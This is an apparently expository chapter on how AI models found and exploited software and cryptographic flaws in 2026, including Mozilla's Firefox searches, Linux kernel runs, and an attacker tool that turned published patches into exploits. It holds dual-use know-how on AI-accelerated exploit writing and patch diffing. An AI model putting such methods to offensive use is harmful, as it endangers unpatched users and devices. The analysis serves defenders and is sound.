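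The government did not identify the weak methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the problem lay in 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. The inference was based on the advisory's list of systems to check. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a private briefing and told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA were affected. Valsorda's reading fits the advisory's text well, but no official has confirmed it.

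On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses had always existed, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule.

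Switching cryptographic methods protects only what people send afterwards. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. No patch can protect those messages, just as no patch can protect the photographs that people have already cropped in Markup and sent. Owners may also have to replace some devices that use the old methods to check their own updates, because the code that does this is permanently in the chip.

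VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. The government had asked the companies to pause this research, but it is unclear whether all of them complied.

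Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure, including time for defenders to prepare, but opposes slowing discovery itself (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks, and that nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the joint statement cites her argument, which doesn't depend on her business.

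As with Rescorla's question about publishing flaws, much depends on how likely somebody else is to make the same discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others could too, although it is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones. The officials' fear of theft is still reasonable, because a finished attack is much easier to steal than to discover, and the companies have good reason to guard their results closely, as they say they are doing. A pause would leave fewer attacks to steal, but defenders would also know less about which methods to abandon first.

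## 2026: AI models search existing code

The AI models that found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 found far more in ordinary programs. When Big Sleep discovered a single flaw in SQLite in 2024, Google announced it as a first. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in Firefox, most of which one model had found. Some engineers began to think that defenders might soon find every flaw in a program.

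### How a model searches a program

A language model by itself only produces text, so security teams connect it to tools that let it read source code, write tests and run them. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one such system, in which engineers ran many copies of the model at once, each on its own temporary machine. They gave each copy one file of Firefox's code, told it that the file contained a bug, and asked for a test that would trigger the bug.

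1. The model reads the file and any other code it needs to understand it.
2. It forms a hypothesis, for example that a number can grow too large for the space that holds it.
3. It writes a web page or a small program that should make this happen, and runs it in a version of Firefox that reports bad memory accesses.
4. If nothing goes wrong, the model changes the test or gives up the hypothesis.
5. If the test works, the system checks whether Mozilla already knows about the flaw and passes new ones to an engineer, who decides how serious they are and arranges a fix.

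One of the flaws involved tables on web pages. A page can tell a table cell to stretch down to the last row, which bypassed Firefox's usual limit on a cell's height. Firefox stored the height in rows as a 16-bit number, which can't exceed 65,535, so a longer table made it overflow. Fuzzers had missed this for years. A fuzzer would have had to choose that setting and also build a table of more than 65,535 rows. Neither step alone was likely to reach new code, so the fuzzer would have discarded inputs that did only one of them. Someone reading the code can see the 16-bit number and look for ways to exceed it.

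A model can also test parts of a program that are hard for fuzzers to reach. Mozilla looked for ways out of Firefox's sandbox by letting the model rewrite the code inside it, as an attacker who had taken over a web page could. For another flaw, the model imitated a malicious server that answers the browser's requests for internet addresses.

The third step made the method practical. Mozilla had earlier asked GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for flaws just by reading code, and got too many false alarms. Suppose 50 of a program's 10,000 functions have a flaw, and a model flags 90% of the flawed functions and 10% of the harmless ones. It then raises 45 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so about 96% of an engineer's investigations would be wasted. If the model has to produce a working test for each alarm, nearly all the false ones disappear.

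As with fuzzing, flaws that don't involve memory are harder to confirm. A model reading Markup's code might well detect that cropped pictures still contain the part that was cropped out, but a person would have to agree that this behaviour was wrong.

Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering the shared templates that the browser's privileged code uses to build its objects. Mozilla had made the templates unchangeable by default instead of fixing each case. In the logs of the 2026 search, Mozilla also saw the model try this route many times without success.

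### Three searches of Firefox

| Model | When | New vulnerabilities | Rated high severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two weeks in early 2026 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Fixed in April 2026 | 271 | 180 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Announced in November 2026 | 81 | 81 |

Anthropic's staff ran the first search. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that they sent Mozilla 112 reports, so most of the bugs they found did not affect security. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 14 serious flaws equalled almost a fifth of the serious flaws Mozilla fixed in all of 2025. The 180 serious flaws from the second search were about two and a half times the 2025 total.

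The jump from 22 to 271 overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla's engineers had built their own system in the meantime. They first tried it with Opus 4.6, which found many more flaws, and improved it before Mythos arrived. Mozilla credits both the better model and the better system. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

Mozilla rates any flaw high severity if normal browsing could trigger it and it causes, for instance, a bad memory access. It assumes that a determined attacker could exploit such a flaw and doesn't spend time checking. Most of these flaws would give an attacker control only of a sandboxed page, so a high rating doesn't mean that the flaw alone would have let an attacker take over someone's computer.

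In November OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model showed that 30 known Firefox issues were more serious than people had thought. OpenAI rated its hacking ability "Critical" on its own risk scale, up from "High" one model generation earlier. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw that testers point out to it, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor.

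Totals for later Firefox releases are harder to interpret. Firefox 159, released in October, contained 167 security fixes. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with finding all of them, but OpenAI counts only 81 new flaws. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains two changes at Mozilla that also affect the numbers. Since September, Mozilla has released new versions more often, so each one covers less time. It also now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw its own staff find, instead of grouping them, so the number of notices would rise even if the number of flaws did not.

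### One flaw in curl, and what small models can do

curl is a free program for fetching data over the internet, and a great deal of other software relies on it. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, expected a long list when Mythos searched it, but the search produced one vulnerability, of low severity. Stenberg called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Other AI tools had already found a dozen or more flaws in curl.

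Curl may have had few flaws left, or Mythos may have been no better than those tools. The first explanation seems more likely, because the same model found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, which experts had also searched for years. Curl's developers have rewritten its average line more than four times, many people and tools have examined it, and it does far less than a browser.

AI tools found vulnerabilities in OpenSSL before Mythos existed. In January 2026 OpenSSL's developers announced twelve vulnerabilities, all reported by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws.

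AISLE then tested whether smaller models could recognise two of the flaws that Anthropic had published. All eight models recognised the 17-year-old FreeBSD overflow described earlier, but only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD. AISLE had made the task much easier by showing the models the relevant code and giving them hints. When the security company Semgrep gave several models the two files without hints, none of them found either flaw. The experiments show that small models can often recognise a flaw once something else has narrowed the search.

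*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that narrows down which code to examine. Conventional programs first picked out suspicious code, such as places where programmers had fixed a mistake in one function but left a similar one elsewhere. A small, freely available model then scored each function, and stronger AI agents and people examined the highest-scoring ones. The small model was poor at judging code on its own. It scored a flawed function above a harmless one 73% of the time, but above its own repaired version only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

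Even so, the system searched more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines and found 187 confirmed memory flaws. This was largely due to the choice of projects, since the team favoured widely used software with no known fuzzing. In a test on 75 known flaws, the model's ranking was only 1.4 times as good as a random order. But attackers can choose neglected projects too, and they can do this first stage without access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted models.

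### "The defects are finite"

In April Mozilla declared that "the defects are finite" and that defenders would at last be able to find them all. It argued that attackers used to benefit from spending months of expensive labour on a single flaw, because skilled people could find flaws that no machine could. If a machine can find whatever a skilled person can, that labour no longer gives attackers an advantage. Mozilla had seen no kind of flaw that people could find and Mythos couldn't.

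Later models might still find kinds of flaws that nobody today understands. Mozilla doubts this, because Firefox's developers built it in separate parts so that people could reason about it. Mozilla also reports that an elite researcher could have found every flaw the model found.

That last observation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Mozilla's engineers judged each flaw when they already had an explanation and a working test, and a flaw is much easier to understand than to find. It also doesn't help much that the number of flaws is finite. Böhme and Falk's rarest flaws were finite in number too, but finding each one took far more machine time than the last.

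Mozilla raises a more serious difficulty in a footnote. As AI does more of the programming, code may become too complicated for people to understand, and its flaws may grow more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. Mozilla calls human comprehensibility essential for critical software, because its whole argument depends on people being able to reason about Firefox.

ISRG, the non-profit that runs the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, agrees that the number of vulnerabilities is finite for practical purposes. It guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could remove perhaps 95% of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. It adds that a project that reached zero probably couldn't know it had, which is an example of Herley's asymmetry.

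### Did the next models find fewer?

Chauvin guessed that Mythos, together with earlier models and tools, had found 70 to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. Later results can test this, because if he is right, no later model could find as many old flaws in that code as Mythos did. He reasoned that nobody had ever searched most of these programs, and that severe flaws are usually easy to spot for anyone who reads the right code looking for them. He made exceptions for flaws that depend on timing, uses of memory that a program has already freed, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. Mozilla's published examples include several of the first two kinds, so Mythos could find at least some of the hard ones.

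The Firefox results fit the guess fairly well. If the 180 serious flaws were 70 to 80% of the total, between 45 and 77 remained. GPT-6 Cyber found 81, which is slightly above that range but less than half of what Mythos had found. The comparison is rough, because Mozilla kept searching in the meantime and its programmers kept changing the code.

The Linux results do not fit a 70% discovery rate. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, who used as a benchmark a press report that Mythos had found 479 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. His students found about 300 with older GPT models. They found about 600 after organising the search better, and about 1,000 after also training the models on the properties of known flaws. If 479 had been 70% of the total, the total would have been only about 680.

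OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run in which the company's model confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 per flaw. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 flaws with the same system, according to Bot Mutiny. Part of the gap may come from flaws that the older model could find but not exploit.

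A third of the 948 flaws were already under public discussion, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. This overlap gives another way to check the guess. If OpenAI's flaws are a fair sample of the exploitable ones in Linux, everybody else had publicly identified about a third of the exploitable flaws. The share they had found is probably higher, because people who find flaws usually keep them private until a fix is ready, but it would have to more than double to reach 70%.

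Chauvin's guess was therefore probably too high for Linux. The kernel has 31 million lines, and Mythos may have searched only some of them well, so the dispute is partly about what counts as reviewed code. The distinction hardly matters to a defender, because an attacker can exploit a flaw just as easily in a poorly searched file.

### From sparse to dense searching

Chauvin's larger argument, which doesn't depend on his percentage, is that attackers and defenders have until now each examined only a small part of the code, because there was so much of it and so little skilled labour. They therefore rarely found the same flaws. This favoured attackers, who can use only the flaws they find that defenders haven't found too. AI makes it possible to search code thoroughly, and if defenders find every flaw, attackers have none left to use.

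The earlier model, in which both sides search independently and equally well, shows how the change might go. If each side finds a share *x* of a program's *V* flaws, the attacker keeps

*V* · *x*(1 − *x*).

| Share each side finds (*x*) | Flaws the attacker keeps, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 250 |
| 0.75 | 188 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 0.95 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 10 |

The attacker keeps the most flaws when each side finds half of them. If each side finds 70 to 80%, Chauvin's estimate for Mythos, the attacker would keep 160 to 210, several times as many as under sparse searching. The number doesn't fall back to 48 until both sides find 95%, ISRG's hopeful figure for the end of 2026. Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult mainly because people install patches slowly. The larger number of flaws left to the attacker would be a second reason.

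An attacker needs only one flaw, so even 10 remaining flaws are plenty. For the attacker to have a 50% chance of having none, each side would have to find about 99.93% of the flaws.

Defenders and attackers may not be equally good at finding flaws. If the defender finds a share *d* and the attacker a share *a*, the attacker is left with *V*·*a*(1 − *d*). Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, and OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. If such a policy lets defenders find 75% of the flaws while attackers still find 5%, the attacker is left with about 13 instead of 48. If attackers then get an equally good model and defenders have not improved, the number rises to 188. Defenders therefore have to keep searching during their head start.

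The formula also assumes that the searches are independent, which is unlikely if both sides use the same model. Suppose a model always finds 400 of the 1,000 flaws, never finds another 400, and finds each of the remaining 200 half the time. Each search finds about 500, but the attacker keeps only about 50 flaws instead of 250, because the two sides can differ only on the 200 uncertain ones. If the defender runs the model five times, the attacker keeps about 3. Chauvin makes the same point without numbers and thinks this overlap would be good for defenders.

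The 400 flaws that this model never finds remain, however. An attacker whose model finds a quarter of them knows of 100 flaws that the defender doesn't. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 flaws in Firefox after months of searching with other models, which suggests that such gaps exist in practice. Defenders can narrow the gap by using several models, as Mozilla does, but attackers can also look for the kinds of flaws that defenders' models tend to miss.

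The timing of the defender's search also matters. Suppose both sides find 90% of 1,000 flaws. If the defender searches before releasing the program, it fixes 900 and the attacker finds 90 of the remaining 100, which is as many zero-days as when the defender searches after release. But each of the 900 fixes creates an N-day if the program is already in use. If the defender fixes the flaws before release, nobody ever runs the faulty version, and the attacker can't find a flaw first and use it while the defender is still searching.

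In May, Mozilla mostly used AI to search code that people were already using, but it planned to have models check every change as programmers submitted it. ISRG recommends these checks for all projects but notes that they can cost too much for volunteers.

### New code brings new flaws

So far *V* has been constant, but programmers add flaws all the time. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its programmers add 20 a month, and searchers remove 5% of its flaws each month. In the first month, searchers remove 50 and the total falls by 30. Searchers remove fewer as the total falls, until it settles at 400, where they remove 20 a month and programmers add 20. In general, the total settles at the number of flaws added each month divided by the share removed.

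| Flaws added each month | Share removed each month | Total settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 400 |
| 20 | 50% | 40 |
| 200 | 5% | 4,000 |
| 200 | 50% | 400 |
| 200, with 90% caught before release | 50% | 40 |

If AI lets programmers write ten times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, the search for flaws must become ten times as effective to keep their total the same. So the security of AI-written code matters as much as AI's skill at finding flaws in existing code.

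The number of flaws AI adds depends on how much code it writes and how many flaws each line contains. In one case, AI agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days. That much code would contain about 535 memory flaws at the rate Google measured for Android's C and C++, and most likely none at the rate for Android's Rust. Google's engineers reviewed their Rust carefully, so code that agents write in a few days could be worse, particularly in its unsafe blocks. Even so, the number of memory flaws probably depends more on the language than on whether a person or a model writes the code, though the language has much less effect on logic errors.

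ISRG also expects AI to favour languages like Rust. It believes that models work better when a language has more constraints, and that Rust code is more likely to be logically correct the first time. ISRG bases this judgement on experience and offers no measurements.

Fixes are new code, so they can be faulty too. An earlier study cited by De Wachter and colleagues found that about 6% of published security patches needed a further patch. If the 948 patches that OpenAI's model wrote for Linux need further patches at the same rate, about 57 will need another. A patch can also be correct but too narrow, for example if it adds a length check to one function and leaves a similar function without one. ISRG advises developers to have a model look for similar flaws before they publish a fix, because attackers will look for them afterwards.

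The number of flaws that Mozilla or the Linux developers fix each month can't show whether fewer flaws remain, because it rises with better searching as well as with worse code. Recording when each flaw was introduced, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would help more. If most of the flaws that models found in late 2026 turn out to be years old, like the 15-year-old and 20-year-old ones among Mozilla's examples, searchers are still working through old flaws. A growing share of recent flaws would mean either that the old ones are running out or that programmers and their AI tools are adding new ones faster. The number of new flaws per line of code would help to tell which.

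## 2026: the race between patches and attacks

When Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, it protected only the people whose copies of Firefox had updated. The fixes slightly increased the risk for everyone else, because anyone can compare a program before and after a patch and see what changed.

### What a patch gives away

Suppose a picture viewer copies captions into a 512-byte buffer without checking their length. An attacker looking for this flaw has to search the whole program, which may have a million lines. The maker then releases a patch that adds a line rejecting captions longer than 512 bytes. An attacker who reads the patch learns where the flaw is and what sort of input triggers it. People are protected from this flaw once they install the patch, but until then they are in more danger than before.

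A software maker can't hide a flaw by keeping quiet about the reason for the patch, because attackers can find clues in the changed code. Attacks using a flaw can also increase by several orders of magnitude after it becomes public, according to a 2012 study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş cited in Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026).

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, expresses the danger as a length of time. A machine is exposed for

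max(0, *T* − *d*/*m*)

days, where *T* is how long its owner takes to install the fix, *d* is how long attackers would need to build a reliable exploit without AI, and *m* is how many times faster AI makes them. If attackers need 30 days and the owner takes 35, the machine is exposed for 5 days. If AI makes attackers 30 times faster, they need one day and the machine is exposed for 34. To get back to 5 days of exposure, the owner would have to install the fix within 6.

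This complicates Rescorla's old question of whether researchers should publish flaws. In the earlier example, secret attacks did a quarter as much harm as public ones, so publishing reduced expected harm only if attackers had more than an 80% chance of finding the flaw anyway. If faster exploits double the harm after publication and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to 89%. But AI also makes attackers more likely to find the flaw on their own, which favors publishing, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

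### From patch to exploit in a day

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well a model could exploit known flaws. They gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked the 40 that looked most promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. It couldn't choose its targets in ExploitGym, the test of 898 known flaws on which GPT-6 Cyber later scored 48.5%. Mosk reports that Mythos exploited 157 of those flaws, or 17%. The conditions of the two tests may have differed, but Mythos clearly did better when it could choose.

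In late August attackers were using two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, before its maker had a fix. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after disclosure, the security company GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations and probably relied on language models too. In one case the attackers took control of an organisation's whole network within minutes of first getting in. A company that installs server updates once a month could have been weeks too late.

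People still ran those attacks. In May the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers for the company, had reported the first zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. As late as September the group had seen no attack that ran from start to finish without a person, but in November its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described one.

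Google found the tool on a server that the operator had left exposed. Whenever the makers of popular web applications announced a patch, the tool compared the old code with the new, used several language models to identify the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Google expects such models to be more efficient for attackers when used on N-days than on zero-days, because with N-days the model has a limited amount of material to examine.

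This evidence comes from one tool on one server. The same machine held scripts for guessing passwords, so it is unclear how many victims fell to exploits that the tool wrote. Riley also reports that AI agents that attack on their own leave conspicuous traces, which for now makes them easier to detect. Still, the tool's methods are not unusual, and other attackers can copy them.

### A head start for thirteen companies

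Software makers can't stop attackers from reading patches, but they can try to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave twelve organisations early access to Mythos for defensive work. The twelve included Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations without naming them. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic already barred them from all its models. Independent researchers who search other companies' software for rewards did not get access either.

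Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used this unequal access to measure what the model did for defenders. Because Anthropic had picked some of the world's largest software makers, Mosk compared growth in published flaws rather than totals. If flaws had doubled at firms without access and quadrupled at firms with it, Mosk would have attributed a doubling to access. The 13 named firms had access, and the main comparison group was 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. The Chinese firms also had AI tools, but weaker ones. On an exploit-writing test used by the US government's AI evaluators, Mythos scored 57.2, the best public American models about 40 and the strongest Chinese model 21.4.

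From October 2025 to September 2026, the firms with access increased their published flaws by an estimated 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 more a month for a firm that had been publishing 29. Flaws that could do serious damage rose about two and a half times. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much as flaws that cause a crash, so the models were finding more than easy memory errors.

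The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant difference between their trends in the months before access, and a test that set the launch date a year earlier showed no effect. Compared with a more similar group, 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40% and less certain, though this comparison had to stop in May because some of those companies may have gained access in June.

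It is also unclear how much of the increase came from Mythos. Published finds by the firms' own security teams rose from about 4 a month per firm to 32, the most direct sign that the model helped. But those finds make up only a third to two-fifths of the rise. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly from people with no credited find in 2024. Some of these newcomers may have worked for other firms with access, while others may have used public models or started looking because of the publicity.

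More established outside researchers turned to other companies' code. Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers and teams who had found flaws in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers who hadn't worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. They were no more likely to stop altogether. If that pattern is real, some of the attention that firms with Mythos no longer needed went to firms without it. Part of the drop may have started before the launch, though, and it is small per person, at about one flaw fewer every two years for researchers who had spent most of their time on the 13 firms' code.

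### Were the extra flaws exploited?

Publishing twice as many flaws could have given attackers twice as many openings. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. That share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, probably mostly because the 13 firms published more flaws. If a firm publishes 1,000 flaws one year and 2,200 the next, and attackers exploit 14 each year, the share drops from 1.4% to 0.6%, although its customers suffer as many attacks as before.

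Mosk found that the number of exploited flaws stayed about the same relative to large firms outside China, and the number of zero-days did not fall. The extra flaws were mostly ones that attackers had not been using. That is reassuring about publishing them, but it doesn't show that finding them prevented any attacks. Mosk calls the fall in the share of flaws that were exploited suggestive, not established, because only 13 firms had access and exploited flaws are rare. The counts are precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise.

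Researchers and others often publish demonstration exploits for known flaws. The number of the 13 firms' flaws with such exploits grew by about two-thirds, roughly as fast as the number of flaws, but attackers did not use more of them. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws. That would explain the calm of spring and summer 2026, but a tool like the one Google found makes capacity less of a limit, because nobody has to choose a target or write anything.

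Two other limits weaken the study. Anthropic chose the firms, so they differ from the comparison groups in ways that no method can fully correct for. Chinese firms, for instance, must report flaws to their government within two days and may not share details with most foreign organisations. Mosk can also see when a maker published a flaw but not when users installed the fix, which determines whether attackers can still harm them.

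### When repairs fall behind

Mosk found no sign that the flood of discoveries slowed repairs. Among flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, the 13 firms took no longer to produce a fix than before. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The main Linux distributors still shipped half of their fixes within a day.

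These figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and published. In May Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, most of them still unpublished. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month. If all of those came from this backlog and nobody found anything new, clearing it would take about 21 months. The comparison is loose, since some of the flaws belong to other partners, but it suggests that finding flaws was no longer the slow step.

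Faghani treats repair as a queue. Each month the backlog grows by the number of newly confirmed flaws and shrinks by the number the team fixes, which is limited by its capacity. If 100 confirmed flaws arrive each month and the team can fix 60, the backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 240 after six months. A team that fixes flaws in the order they arrive would then need four months to reach a new one.

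| Fixes a month, with 100 flaws arriving | Waiting after six months | Wait for a new flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 240 | 4 months |
| 80 | 120 | 6 weeks |
| 100 | 0 | None |

A surge like this can end, because the model eventually finds all the old flaws it can. Suppose that happens after six months and arrivals fall to 50 a month, the rate at which programmers add new flaws. The team that fixes 60 a month then shrinks its backlog by 10 a month and needs two more years to clear it. If programmers add more than 60 a month, the team never clears the backlog, however well the model searches.

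In the model, a team that receives more reports than it can assess also gets worse at telling urgent flaws from trivial ones, so dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. Under one setting of the model, a team that receives twice as many reports as it can handle prioritizes half as well, which doubles the exposure from the same backlog.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws eight times faster than before. Doubling the repair capacity lowered the risk score to 0.66. Weakening the links between systems by 60%, which makes it harder for an attacker to move from one to the next, left it at 0.83. Doing both gave 0.62. According to the paper's summary, weakening the links can beat faster repair in networks built around a few hubs, but faster repair did better in this simulation, which used such a network. Because the inputs are assumed rather than measured, the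 ranking is more useful than the exact scores.

### Volunteers at the end of the queue

Much of the software that everyone depends on comes from volunteers, who can't hire more people to fix flaws as a large company can. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that AI has made it easy to find suspected flaws, but confirming and fixing them still takes human time, and that open-source projects are affected most.

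To illustrate their accounting, suppose an AI tool produces 1,000 reports at $2 each, 100 of which describe real vulnerabilities, and checking each report takes an hour and costs $100. Producing the reports costs $2,000 and checking them costs $100,000, so each real vulnerability costs $1,020 to find, of which $20 is for the AI. Making the AI free would save 2%. If each report came with a working test that cut the checking to six minutes, the cost per vulnerability would fall to $120.

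A stranger who sends the reports pays only the $20. The volunteer does the $1,000 of labour, then still has to write or review a patch, test it and release it. Project Glasswing had a similar imbalance. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for drafting patches as well as finding flaws, but someone who knows the program has to decide whether to accept each patch.

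Open-source projects also often publish a fix in their public code days or weeks before users receive a version that includes it. Anyone watching the code, or running a tool like the one Google found to watch it, can start work on an exploit during that time.

### Machines that never get the patch

Phones and browsers usually update themselves, but many other devices go without updates because the owner doesn't know one exists, the maker no longer produces updates, or a hospital can't take a machine out of service to test the new version. Some flaws are permanent, like those in the start-up code of the Nintendo Switch and in older YubiKeys.

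In Mosk's data, the exploited flaws in Chinese firms' products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and use together. Attackers were already exploiting only a quarter of these flaws when they became public, compared with more than half for the Glasswing firms. The median delay between publication and the first evidence of an attack was 175 days, compared with zero for the Glasswing firms. Part of that delay is slow detection, since few people monitor home routers. But a flaw that is still useful to attackers half a year after publication must still be unpatched on many devices.

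Suppose a maker sold a million cameras with the same flaw and a fifth of the owners install the fix, leaving 800,000 vulnerable. If owners throw away a tenth of the remaining cameras each year, about 470,000 are still vulnerable after five years. Attackers once ignored many obscure devices, because a flaw in 5,000 old thermostats wasn't worth a week of a specialist's time. If a model can write the exploit for a few dollars, those devices become worth attacking.

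Finding more flaws does not protect these machines. Their owners can replace them, disconnect them, or put them behind a firewall, a filter that limits which network traffic can reach them. Like a sandbox, a firewall helps only if it has no reachable flaw of its own, so it needs updates too.

### Does hiding the source code help?

Keeping source code secret so that patches reveal less to attackers has a bad reputation. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, and most security engineers take the same view of software. Ross Anderson argued that under ideal conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally, while Park and Park found that secrecy favours attackers because it discourages well-meaning hackers more than it discourages them.

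Suppose it costs $50,000 of effort to examine a closed program and nothing to examine an open one, and anyone who looks is sure to find a flaw. A well-meaning hacker would earn a $10,000 reward for the flaw, while a criminal could make $200,000 from it. The well-meaning hacker would examine only the open program, but the criminal would be willing to examine both. Fewer people would therefore examine the closed program, and most of those who did would be hostile.

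In Park and Park's model, "open" covers systems with published source and also systems whose makers pay for reports or promise not to sue researchers. A company can do both while keeping its code private. The proof needs enough hackers to cover the systems, but not a huge number. If five hackers on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. If everyone has to pay even a little to examine an open system, the proof fails, although Park and Park think the conclusion would still hold in practice.

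AI changes the costs for both attackers and defenders. If a model that reads machine code cuts the cost of examining the closed program from $50,000 to $500, well-meaning hackers will examine it too, and the difference between open and closed programs shrinks. Keeping source code secret also protects patches less, because attackers can compare a program's machine code before and after a patch.

The best argument for closed source in 2026 is that the maker of a closed program can run the best available AI model on its source code, while everyone else has to work from the machine code. The model leaves this out because its players are hackers choosing targets. Microsoft and Apple had this advantage during Project Glasswing. It lasts only while AI models read source code much better than machine code, and it goes only to makers who search their code for flaws. A maker that hides its code and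 doesn't search it also loses reports from outsiders who would have found its flaws.

### How break-ins begin

Many attackers don't need a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues compare the 2025 reports from Verizon, which collects data on breaches from many organisations, and Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins for clients.

| How the attackers got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
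| Software flaw | 20% | 33% |
| Stolen passwords or other credentials | 22% | 16% |
| Deceptive emails | 16% | 14% |

Mandiant's percentages cover only cases in which it could identify the method, and clients probably call it in for more serious attacks, which may be why flaws account for a larger share of its cases. Both reports mainly describe incidents from 2024, so they can't show what the models of 2026 have done.

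These figures do show limits to what better software could achieve. If every vulnerability disappeared and attackers changed nothing else, between two-thirds and four-fifths of break-ins would still happen. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers would switch methods, because they use whichever way in is cheapest. The figures also show limits to the damage from cheap exploits. If AI doubled the number of break-ins through software flaws and other break-ins stayed the same, Verizon's total would rise by 20% and Mandiant's by 33%. Those are serious increases, but smaller than headlines about AI hackers suggest.

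AI also helps with the other methods. In September Google reported that attackers had used AI agents to steal credentials in under six hours. Its November report describes a suspected North Korean group that ran fake recruiter profiles, a kind of deception that patches can't prevent.

### Who expects the defenders to win

Mozilla is the most confident, and expects defenders to find all the flaws. That is plausible for Mozilla, which has the source code, a good model, plenty of people to write fixes, and a browser that updates itself. People who believe that careful engineers can write flawless software share its long-term optimism, and Chauvin also expects defenders to gain in the end. The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued for years that AI will favour attackers at first, because the world still runs on older code, and defenders in the long run, because makers can search a program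 for flaws before they release it.

Faghani and Pesoli and colleagues are more worried about what happens after somebody finds a flaw. Their concern applies very well to a software library maintained by a volunteer or a factory's control computer, but hardly to Firefox. Mosk adds that once attackers have comparable models, the outcome will depend on which side is better.

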